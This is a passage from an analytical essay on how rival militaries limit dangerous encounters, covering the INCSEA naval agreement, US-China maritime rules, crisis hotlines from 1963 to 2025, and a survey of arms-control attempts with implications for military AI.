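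The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, as Pentagon officials had already done because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that a postponement might let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Pentagon took his advice, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

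The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. Their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When Soviet officers visited Washington the next year, their programme included a visit to a home and garden shop in the Virginia suburbs.

The reviews changed what both navies did. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviet side complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers near US exercises, the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman took a hard line on the Soviet Union and had no obvious wish to flatter it, but he also wanted his fleet to operate close to Soviet waters, which INCSEA did not prevent.

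### How much did incidents fall?

The most specific figures come from Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy lawyer, who writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. However, these figures cover only two points in time, do not separate near-collisions from rude gestures, and come from the American side.

Winkler's book describes a sharp fall in the number and severity of incidents. Bogart's review of the book, *Incidents at Sea*, says Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters. At 100 a year, the navies would have passed that total in less than three years, so the list must leave out most of the minor cases counted in the annual figure, and the two counts cannot be combined into a single trend.

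Détente, the relaxation of US-Soviet relations in the early 1970s, could explain the early drop just as well as the agreement. Both began at about the same time, and one helped produce the other. The early 1980s are a better test because détente had collapsed by then. FAS quotes Lehman as saying in 1985 that incidents were still "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". If better relations had been the main cause, incidents should have returned to near their old level.

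The navies might also have met less often, because the American fleet shrank by more than a third between 1968 and 1974 as the Vietnam War wound down and old ships retired. But the Soviet fleet was spending more time at sea. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, more than 90 Soviet ships and submarines gathered in the Mediterranean near about 60 American ones, and the two fleets shadowed each other for weeks without a serious collision. In the early 1980s, the US Navy exercised closer to the Soviet coast than before.

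Changes in reporting probably made the apparent fall in incidents smaller. Before 1972 a captain had little to gain from reporting a close pass. Afterwards his report could support a formal complaint, so a larger share of incidents should have reached headquarters. On balance, INCSEA probably reduced dangerous encounters, although nobody can say by how much.

The Chinese historian Zhang is more sceptical in *Beyond Competition*, which draws on American records of the negotiations. He concludes that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its strategy, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". This is a fair account of INCSEA's limits, since the navies went on following each other and rehearsing for war. But collisions and mock attacks were the form of confrontation most likely to start a fight by accident, so the change was worthwhile.

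### Why two hostile navies kept to it

In a 1985 article the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called INCSEA a quiet success for arms control, and later writers have mostly repeated his reasons for its success. Officers on both sides wanted to avoid collisions, which kill sailors and end careers. They met privately, so neither government had to defend each compromise in public. The agreement didn't limit force levels, so nobody had to argue about which side would gain an advantage. Crews could see for themselves whether the other side was obeying. The annual review gave each navy a way to complain without retaliating at sea.

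The Soviet navy had a further reason. At the 1984 review, after a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan, Rear Admiral Kurth found his Soviet counterparts ready to do everything possible to save the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) explains this by quoting Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, who thought that Soviet officers valued dealing directly with the US Navy because it "set their service apart from the rest". American delegates were proud of the agreement too, and there is much less Soviet testimony to check their accounts against. But if the Soviet navy did value these meetings, it risked losing them by driving the Americans away.

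As in the repeated game, quick detection and a way to clear up false alarms probably helped the restraint to last. Neither would have helped much if one side had wanted the encounters to be dangerous.

### The Black Sea in 1988 and the agreement that followed

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, which were sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The American ships were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. Moscow denied that they had this right there.

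INCSEA set rules for safe manoeuvring on the high seas, so it could not settle this dispute over whether the Americans could be in these territorial waters at all. The two governments instead negotiated a common interpretation of the law on innocent passage, which they signed in September 1989.

A few months earlier, their top military officers had signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which extended the INCSEA approach to armies and air forces. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four activities by forces operating near the other side's in peacetime: straying across a border, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side inside a jointly designated "special caution area", and interfering with command and control networks.

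Under the agreement, a pilot who strays across a border must call the other side on a listed radio frequency, consider its instructions, and then leave or go to a designated place. The hosts must look after the crew and let them contact their own officials. If a unit finds interference with its communications, it may tell the other side's forces nearby. If those forces establish that they are causing the interference, they must stop it promptly.

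Under this last procedure, the side that suffers the interference reports it and the other checks its own systems, so no inspector has to examine anyone's equipment. A force that was jamming on purpose could deny it, so the procedure is useful mainly for accidents, which it was meant to address. A joint military commission was to meet every year to consider compliance with the agreement. The agreement took effect in January 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than two years later, so the hostile superpowers it was written for had little time to test it.

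### Russian encounters since 2014

INCSEA remained in force with Russia but did not prevent a new series of close passes after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017, another came within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

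The old dispute over fixed distances now mattered more. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained in 2016 that INCSEA set no minimum distance. The US Navy still opposed fixed distances, but Moss suggested in his U.S. Naval Institute article that it reconsider. American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and a fast, low pass leaves a captain seconds to judge what the pilot intends. Radar and satellite navigation also make distances far easier to measure than in 1972. Moss's case is strong for accidents and careless flying but weaker for a pilot ordered to intimidate, who could fly just outside the limit or ignore it.

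The annual reviews have become irregular. Moss mentions breaks of several years, and the US Congress restricted cooperation with the Russian military after Russia annexed Crimea. Delegations met in Moscow in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, and then each summer until 2019. The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The last session the US Navy is known to have announced took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

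Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came nine months later. In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in autumn 2021, as gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026) reported. The restored contacts could make it easier to resume the reviews, but they do not replace meetings of naval officers about particular incidents.

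Eleven other NATO members, including Britain, Germany, France, Norway and Turkey, signed incidents agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Denmark did not, and in October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said the Danish government had refused to discuss one. The embassy complained that a Danish helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June. In September a Russian corvette fired two red signal flares towards another Danish helicopter, according to Карташов (2026) in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper.

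This is Russia's account of the encounters, but it does show Moscow asking for safety rules in a sea where it says the other side is coming too close. A state watched at close range has an obvious reason to want rules that keep the watchers farther away.

### The rules between the United States and China

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. According to a comparison published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement includes many provisions from INCSEA, such as annual private consultations, but leaves out the special signals. Three years later, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, and the two governments had trouble reaching each other afterward.

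In 2013 an American warship had to swerve to avoid a Chinese naval vessel that was trying to block its path in the South China Sea. The next year a Chinese fighter flew within 30 feet of a US Navy plane, according to American officials cited in Marine Link's *Despite Agreements, U.S.-China Naval Risks Linger* (2015).

In April 2014 navies from around the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Under the code, naval ships should keep a safe distance, use common signals, and avoid actions such as aiming weapons at one another. That November the United States and China concluded two memoranda, also voluntary, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on behaviour during encounters. They added a section on encounters between aircraft to the second memorandum in 2015.

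| Arrangement | Parties | What it gives crews | Where complaints go |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Binding rules and special signals | Naval attachés and an annual review |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Binding procedures for four kinds of accident or interference | Defence attachés and a joint commission |
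| Maritime consultation, 1998 | United States and China | General principles, no special signals | Annual consultations |
| CUES, 2014 | Western Pacific navies | Voluntary rules and common signals | No dedicated body |
| Encounters memorandum, 2014 | United States and China | Voluntary rules for ships and, from 2015, aircraft | Annual assessment within the 1998 consultations |

CUES does not apply to coast guards or civilian vessels, which China often uses to press its claims in disputed waters. Kulkarni, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *Crisis Avoidance*, asked experts from across the region to rank ways of making encounters safer. Extending the code to these vessels and making it binding ranked near the bottom. The experts' first choice was a set of regional centres to which states would have to report incidents. At present, governments publicise the incidents that suit them, and there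 is no shared record for judging whether any rule is working.

### The Pentagon's count of risky intercepts

Between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, the Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the Indo-Pacific, and about 100 more involving allies and partners. The intercepts of US aircraft outnumbered those in the previous decade, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The average therefore rose from fewer than about 18 a year to about 90. Chinese pilots approached other aircraft at high speed, flew barrel rolls close to them and released flares in front of them.

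The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) says that China had made fewer such intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023 but continued unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces. In May 2024, for example, a Chinese fighter fired flares in the path of an Australian helicopter over the Yellow Sea.

These figures have serious gaps. The Pentagon decides which intercepts count as risky, and without the number of American flights, the total does not show how likely any one flight was to face such an intercept. China publishes no matching count of American behaviour it considers dangerous. But a rise this large is hard to dismiss unless the Pentagon sharply changed its criteria.

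The written rules, including the encounters memorandum, stayed in force unchanged while the intercepts multiplied and then declined. The decline came at about the time Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 and agreed to resume military talks. This suggests that Chinese commanders were following political instructions. The Pentagon infers the same from Beijing's public defence of "forceful countermeasures" against flights it considers provocative. If they were, better signals would have made little difference, because the Chinese pilots were not confused about the rules.

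### Talks that stop when relations are bad

In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the maritime consultations, along with other military talks, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. During 2023 the Chinese military mostly refused, cancelled or ignored American requests for contact, according to the Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report*. The consultations resumed in April 2024.

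The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that China uses such meetings to punish or reward the United States. The American navy nearly did much the same in 1980 by postponing the review over the *Harlan County*, but the United States decided it needed the meeting more when encounters were getting worse. China, however, closed the forum during the two years in which the Pentagon recorded its highest number of risky intercepts.

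The forum is open again in late 2026. Working-level officers met in Hawaii in May. The two militaries held their annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how each had carried out the encounters memorandum, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also discussed topics for 2027. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of the month.

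Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed in September to sign a further memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". By mid-November, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing it down, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. So China is not always the reluctant party. Regular meetings are a good sign, but relations between the two presidents are unusually warm at the moment, and it is not yet clear that the forum can survive another crisis over Taiwan.

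### Would safety rules encourage American patrols?

The arrangements between the United States and China share most of the features that analysts credit for INCSEA's success. Officers meet in private, neither side has to cut its forces, and crews can see what the other side does. Those features therefore can't be enough to make such arrangements succeed. The two countries seem to lack a shared view of whether the encounters should be happening.

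The Soviet Union had a global navy and, like the United States, wanted free use of the oceans. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Beijing may see the danger of close intercepts as useful because it gives Washington a reason to fly fewer surveillance missions. A rule that made those missions safe would remove that reason and might appear to accept them as legitimate. The Pentagon similarly says the intercepts are meant to pressure the United States and others to reduce or stop lawful operations near areas that China claims.

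Writing from the American side, Pedrozo argued in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* against copying INCSEA because the two countries' readings of the law of the sea "are diametrically opposed and cannot be reconciled". He also thought such an agreement would give China's navy a status it had not earned, since it lacked the Soviet navy's global reach.

A safety rule need not settle the legal question. INCSEA let American ships watch Soviet exercises without requiring Moscow to approve, and the 1989 agreement expressly left rights of navigation and overflight unchanged. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* proposes using the annual assessment of incidents to discuss disputed legal terms, such as the "due regard" that states owe one another at sea. China has also accepted rules for encounters since 2014 and still reviews them every year, which suggests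 that it does not see them only as a licence for American patrols.

This answer works for accidents, which neither side wants, but it gives Beijing no reason to stop risky intercepts that it orders on purpose. Risky intercepts have done little to keep the Americans out, though, since their flights continued through all 180 on record.

China's interests may be changing faster than its legal position. Pedrozo's remark about global reach is now out of date. In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers flew together into the air defence identification zone off Alaska, where the United States asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, and in early 2025 Chinese warships sailed around Australia. As China's crews spend more time near other countries' coasts, they will increasingly need the ships and aircraft sent to meet them to keep a safe distance.

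## Hotlines and crisis messages

Unlike the rules for encounters at sea, a hotline leads to restraint only if a message changes what one side decides to do. Governments have used hotlines to explain accidents and arrange ceasefires, but also to send threats, and sometimes the other side has not answered.

### From the Cuban crisis to the 1963 link

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Nikita Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took almost 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full. It offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next day also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that Khrushchev had the second letter broadcast on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Kennedy's advisers had to guess why the terms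 had changed. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports home by commercial telegram, and a courier collected them by bicycle.

A faster line would have solved only part of the problem, because it could not have stopped either leader from lying. Khrushchev had earlier assured Kennedy that he would not put such missiles in Cuba, and the diplomats who carried that assurance lost credibility when it proved false.

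In 1958, Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). The United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled until after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

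The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters because officials feared that leaders speaking aloud might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be poorly translated, whereas writing gave them time to think. Under the memorandum, reproduced by FAS, Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government translated what it received. Each side also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Maranzani wrote for the History website that operators have tested the system every hour since 1963, for many years by sending each other passages of literature.

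The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. They added fax in 1986 and email in 2008. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, cites warnings from 1983 and 1991 that the link would probably not survive a nuclear exchange of any size. The link would therefore be most likely to fail when leaders needed it to stop a war already under way.

### Six days in June 1967

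The hotline's first real test came when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow armed the Arab states and Washington supported Israel, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would step in. Neither had used the line for more than three weeks as the crisis built up. On 5 June, a few hours after the fighting began, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message since the link opened, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That morning Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, discovered that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had it connected to the White House.

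Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and, following their answer, addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the Russians wondered whether Johnson was mocking them.

Two of the exchanges dealt with the kind of misunderstanding the line was meant to prevent. Egypt claimed that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. On 6 June Johnson told Kosygin that it was false and that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. According to a note to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers for days and could see that they had stayed at least 200 miles from the fighting.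 Moscow checked with the ships, which confirmed Johnson's account, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson this, and American diplomats went on rebutting the charge.

On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American aircraft were heading to the scene only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Thompson thought the message made "a big impression on the Russians". The Americans also sent word through the embassies, so Moscow would have heard anyway, though perhaps not before its ships reported American warplanes flying east.

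The last day was more dangerous because Israel was still advancing in Syria despite a ceasefire resolution. Kosygin warned Johnson that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped. The message times recorded in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show how quickly the two leaders could now communicate.

| Washington time, 10 June | Message |
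|---|---|
| 8:48 | Kosygin threatens military action |
| 9:39 | Johnson replies that he is pressing Israel to stop, and asks for help in reaching Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin says Israel is still advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson asks Kosygin to confirm that he has contacted the Syrians |
| 11:31 | Kosygin confirms it |
| 11:58 | Johnson closes with a hope for lasting peace |

Johnson sent Moscow a polite, reassuring reply by teleprinter 51 minutes after the threat, although his advisers had worried that politeness would look like backing down. He also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. The CIA director, Richard Helms, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once (Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*). The order may have gone out too late to affect Soviet decisions.

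It is hard to credit the hotline with ending the crisis, because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. According to Thompson, tension eased after televised UN proceedings showed that Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements. The hotline gave Johnson a quick, private way to answer an ultimatum that had come over the same line.

Simon and Simon also suspect that Moscow drafted Kosygin's first message before the war to gain time for its allies. Their evidence is that the message was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan were already fighting. This is circumstantial, and Moscow may have been slow to learn what was happening. They found that the hotline worked faster than the rest of Soviet diplomacy. On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal, but before Kosygin replied, the Soviet ambassador at the UN had accepted a ceasefire without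 one, which was worse for Moscow's allies.

### The 1973 war and messages sent as pressure

By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon exchanged 30 messages that month and sent only eight of them by hotline. Brezhnev first used it on 23 October, when Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire the superpowers had arranged. His message, reproduced in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m. that he would insist on Israeli compliance, but the fighting continued.

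Simon and Simon argue that leaders kept using the hotline, even though it was slower, because it had become a symbol. A leader who used it was asking his rival to set suspicion aside during the crisis. This could work as long as the messages stayed private and both sides agreed there was a crisis.

A comparison of two Soviet threats seems to support them. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the Americans would not join it in sending troops to Egypt. The archive copy of *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* comes from the files of the ordinary diplomatic channel. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide, a much stronger reaction than Johnson's to a blunter threat sent by hotline. Two days later Brezhnev went back to the hotline, and Nixon answered twice within hours.

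But other differences between 1967 and 1973 probably mattered more than the choice of channel. In 1973, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, believed that Soviet leaders were exploiting Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal, and he wanted to shock them into backing down. In both wars, the Soviet threat came when an Arab ally was close to disaster, and the Americans responded partly by moving or alerting forces. Simon and Simon also chose two crises that ended well, so their cases cannot show how often such appeals fail.

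Leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure. Kissinger wrote that he and an aide drafted a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm or inflame a crisis depending on the messages leaders send. A threat that arrives quickly and clearly may still be safer than one an adversary has to infer from troop movements, but it can also commit the sender to a position that would have been easier to abandon if left vague.

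### Calls that Beijing did not take

The Soviet Union and the United States answered each other's crisis messages, but China was slow to respond to the United States after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The collision killed the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members. For about 12 hours, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, and his staff could not get a substantive response, even though Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but their armed forces had none.

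China's foreign ministry said that the American plane had turned suddenly into the fighter, and that the United States bore full responsibility and owed an apology. Chinese writers on crisis management have attributed the silence to the collision happening on a Sunday, and to the need for the foreign ministry and the armed forces to compare accounts and get a decision from top leaders before anyone could speak for China. American officials mostly concluded that Chinese officials would not answer the phone in a crisis. Both explanations can be true, since an official who may be punished for saying the wrong thing has good reason not to answer.

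The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2007, after years of Chinese reluctance, and set it up the following year. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Five days later a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said China had refused because the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation between the two militaries. American officials said that the balloon was there to spy, and that the two militaries most needed to talk when relations were bad.

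This stems from a disagreement about what a crisis call is for. American officials want to talk first, to stop an incident growing, and settle the blame later, while Chinese officials tend to want the other side to accept responsibility before they talk. Chinese officials also worry that a hotline, like a safety rule, would encourage American patrols near China. Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, said in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

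China risked little by refusing Austin's call, since the US had already shot down the balloon and diplomats could still talk. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met the US secretary of state in Munich two weeks later. The refusal is therefore good evidence that China will refuse a call to show displeasure, but weaker evidence of what it would do if ships were firing.

China has answered calls in more dangerous circumstances. In October 2020 and January 2021, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Both times, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and reassured him. Staff arranged both calls in advance, and the two men had known each other for years.

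### The India–Pakistan line in May 2025

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. It dates from 1971, and the two headquarters have used it for routine weekly contact for decades. On 10 May 2025, after four days of air, missile and drone strikes, Major General Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan spoke to Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai of India. They agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m. Indian time.

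The hotline worked poorly. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan's embassy in Delhi asked for the call at 12:37, and the Pakistani side then had technical trouble connecting. The officers spoke at 3:35, nearly three hours after the request. India also says that it tried the hotline after its first strikes on 7 May, to explain that it had hit terrorist sites, and that Pakistan rebuffed it and promised a severe response. The hotline helped end the fighting on the fourth day after failing to slow it on the first, so something else must have changed in between.

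India and Pakistan disagree about what led to the ceasefire. India says that its strikes on Pakistani air bases on the morning of the ceasefire led Pakistan to ask for a halt, and denies that anyone mediated. Pakistan credits American mediation, and thanked Donald Trump, who announced the ceasefire before either country did. The US secretary of state and vice-president had spent two days calling leaders on both sides. The timing fits both accounts, and the strikes and the mediation probably both mattered.

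The officers made the terms of the ceasefire precise. A general who can order units to stop firing can agree on an hour and on what the halt covers more easily than a foreign mediator can. The call also let India present the ceasefire as purely bilateral, which made it easier to accept. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but firing had largely stopped by the time the officers spoke again on 12 May.

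An earlier case is more worrying for anyone who hopes hotlines will handle accidents. On 9 March 2022 India launched a cruise missile by mistake, and it flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two armies had a working hotline for this kind of event, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later.

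### When a line is likely to help

A hotline depends first on political willingness, because no equipment can make a government answer. Egilsson (2003), in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, argues that states have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige over usefulness in a crisis. If so, the opening of a new line is weak evidence that anyone will use it. Willingness also depends on what a government would appear to concede by communicating. Kosygin could write to Johnson without accepting blame, but Beijing seems to have thought that taking Austin's call would mean treating the shootdown as normal.

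The person who answers a hotline also needs the authority to respond. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, the Soviet leadership was in session throughout, so Kosygin could reply within minutes. A duty officer who must first seek approval can do little more than take a message. In September 2024, the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Southern Theatre Command held their first video call, which connected the officers who control many of the ships and aircraft that encounter each other.

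Practice solves the smaller problems with hotlines, but it did not lead India to report its stray missile. Hourly tests reveal a broken circuit, and regular contact teaches officers how to address each other, which Johnson's operators had to work out during a war. The annual INCSEA reviews gave naval officers the same familiarity.

Even a prompt answer is useless if the receiver cannot believe it. Johnson's denial about the carriers worked because Soviet ships could check it. In Syria in February 2018, American officers used a line to the Russian military to ask about a force advancing on a base with American troops. The Russians said the force was not theirs. American aircraft then attacked it, and it included many Russian mercenaries. Although both sides had used the line, a false or ignorant answer contributed to heavy Russian casualties.

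A hotline can do only so much for a tacit agreement, because a state that has broken a limit on purpose will also call it an accident. An explanation prevents retaliation only if the rival has some way to tell the two apart. That would be a problem for any hotline that dealt with military AI, including the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that this channel has no means of verification. An officer could report that a software fault had sent an uncrewed aircraft across a border, but the other side could check only whether the aircraft turned back.

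## Comparisons across many weapons and agreements

A single truce, hotline or naval agreement may have succeeded or failed for reasons specific to that case. Researchers who compare dozens of cases can see which features recur, but they have to reduce each case to a few labels, which leaves out much of the evidence about why a state held back.

### Forty-four attempts to limit weapons

The broadest survey is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. They built on work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who had each listed features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Both scholars thought effectiveness was probably the most important feature, because states rarely give up a weapon that can do something no other weapon can.

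The survey's summary table has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Each entry gives the legal status, the type of limit, the motive and the outcome. An attempt counts as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states broke the rule or it later collapsed. The entries are known historical attempts, not a random sample, so the share of successes doesn't give the odds that a new agreement would succeed.

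CNAS explains the outcomes by how desirable and feasible each limit was. Desirability depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness", which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of destabilizing a crisis. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas but also far more useful, so most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. Gas still has some military value, because soldiers fight worse in masks. States can therefore give up even a useful weapon, particularly if they fear that an enemy would use it in return.

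Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states have to take part. Rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others did especially badly. The table lists three clear examples as failures (the early limits on bombing undefended cities, the limits on submarine attacks, and the 1980 rules on landmines) and a fourth, the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons, as a mixed success. Complete bans generally did better. Complicated rules lasted longer when they limited what two superpowers built in peacetime.

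This is a reason to doubt any wartime rule that would allow AI targeting under some conditions and forbid it under others. INCSEA also regulated conduct in detail and worked, but the crews who followed it were not trying to win a war.

The survey finds AI hard to limit for three reasons. It has many civilian uses, armies are still learning what to use it for, and outsiders cannot see what software a weapon is running. A rule of "no AI" would be much less clear than "no gas", and about as practical as a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialize. The survey therefore focuses on limits on particular uses. It suggests that states could agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, because rivals can watch the ships, but that rivals probably could not observe a limit on AI in nuclear command.

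States accept limits more easily before their armies depend on a weapon, but drafters of early rules have to guess how the technology will develop. The 1899 ban on gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this kind of loophole by prohibiting lasers designed to blind, whatever their power. That worked partly because armies could still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily. A ban based on what a weapon is designed to do would be harder to apply to AI because the same software can serve several purposes.

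### Does it matter whether a limit is legally binding?

CNAS concludes that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". Sorting the 44 entries by legal form shows how much evidence supports this.

| Legal form | Entries | Mostly successful | Mixed, partial or short-lived | Failed | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | 37 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Written but not binding | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
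| No explicit agreement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never ratified | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The binding agreements show that legal force does not guarantee success. Comparing them with informal limits provides much weaker evidence because there are so few informal limits. Even if tacit limits failed half the time, three chosen at random would have a one-in-eight chance of all succeeding.

The three tacit entries are also doubtful examples of mutual restraint:

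- **Sawback bayonets, First World War.** Germany withdrew these on its own after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught with them.
- **Neutron bombs, 1970s.** These weapons were meant to kill people while doing less damage to buildings. The United States halted a planned deployment in Europe after public opposition, and France and China tested neutron bombs in the 1980s.
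- **Anti-satellite weapons, 1970s and 1980s.** This is the best of the three, because Congress made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. But by then the Soviet leader had announced a conditional moratorium, so part of the bargain was explicit.

The table's three written but non-binding agreements all restrict exports. Countries that already have missile or chemical industries have their own reasons to keep the technology from others, so these agreements are weak evidence of whether rivals will restrain themselves. The Korean War sanctuaries, the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium and the 1991 nuclear pledges would have been better evidence, but the table omits them.

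In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024), like Lipson, finds informal measures quicker and more flexible than formal ones but easier to abandon. She therefore considers them less durable. If the parties have not agreed on verification, a government may be unable to prove a violation without revealing how its intelligence services found it. Péczeli counts executive agreements as formal, so by her definition INCSEA is a success for formal arms control.

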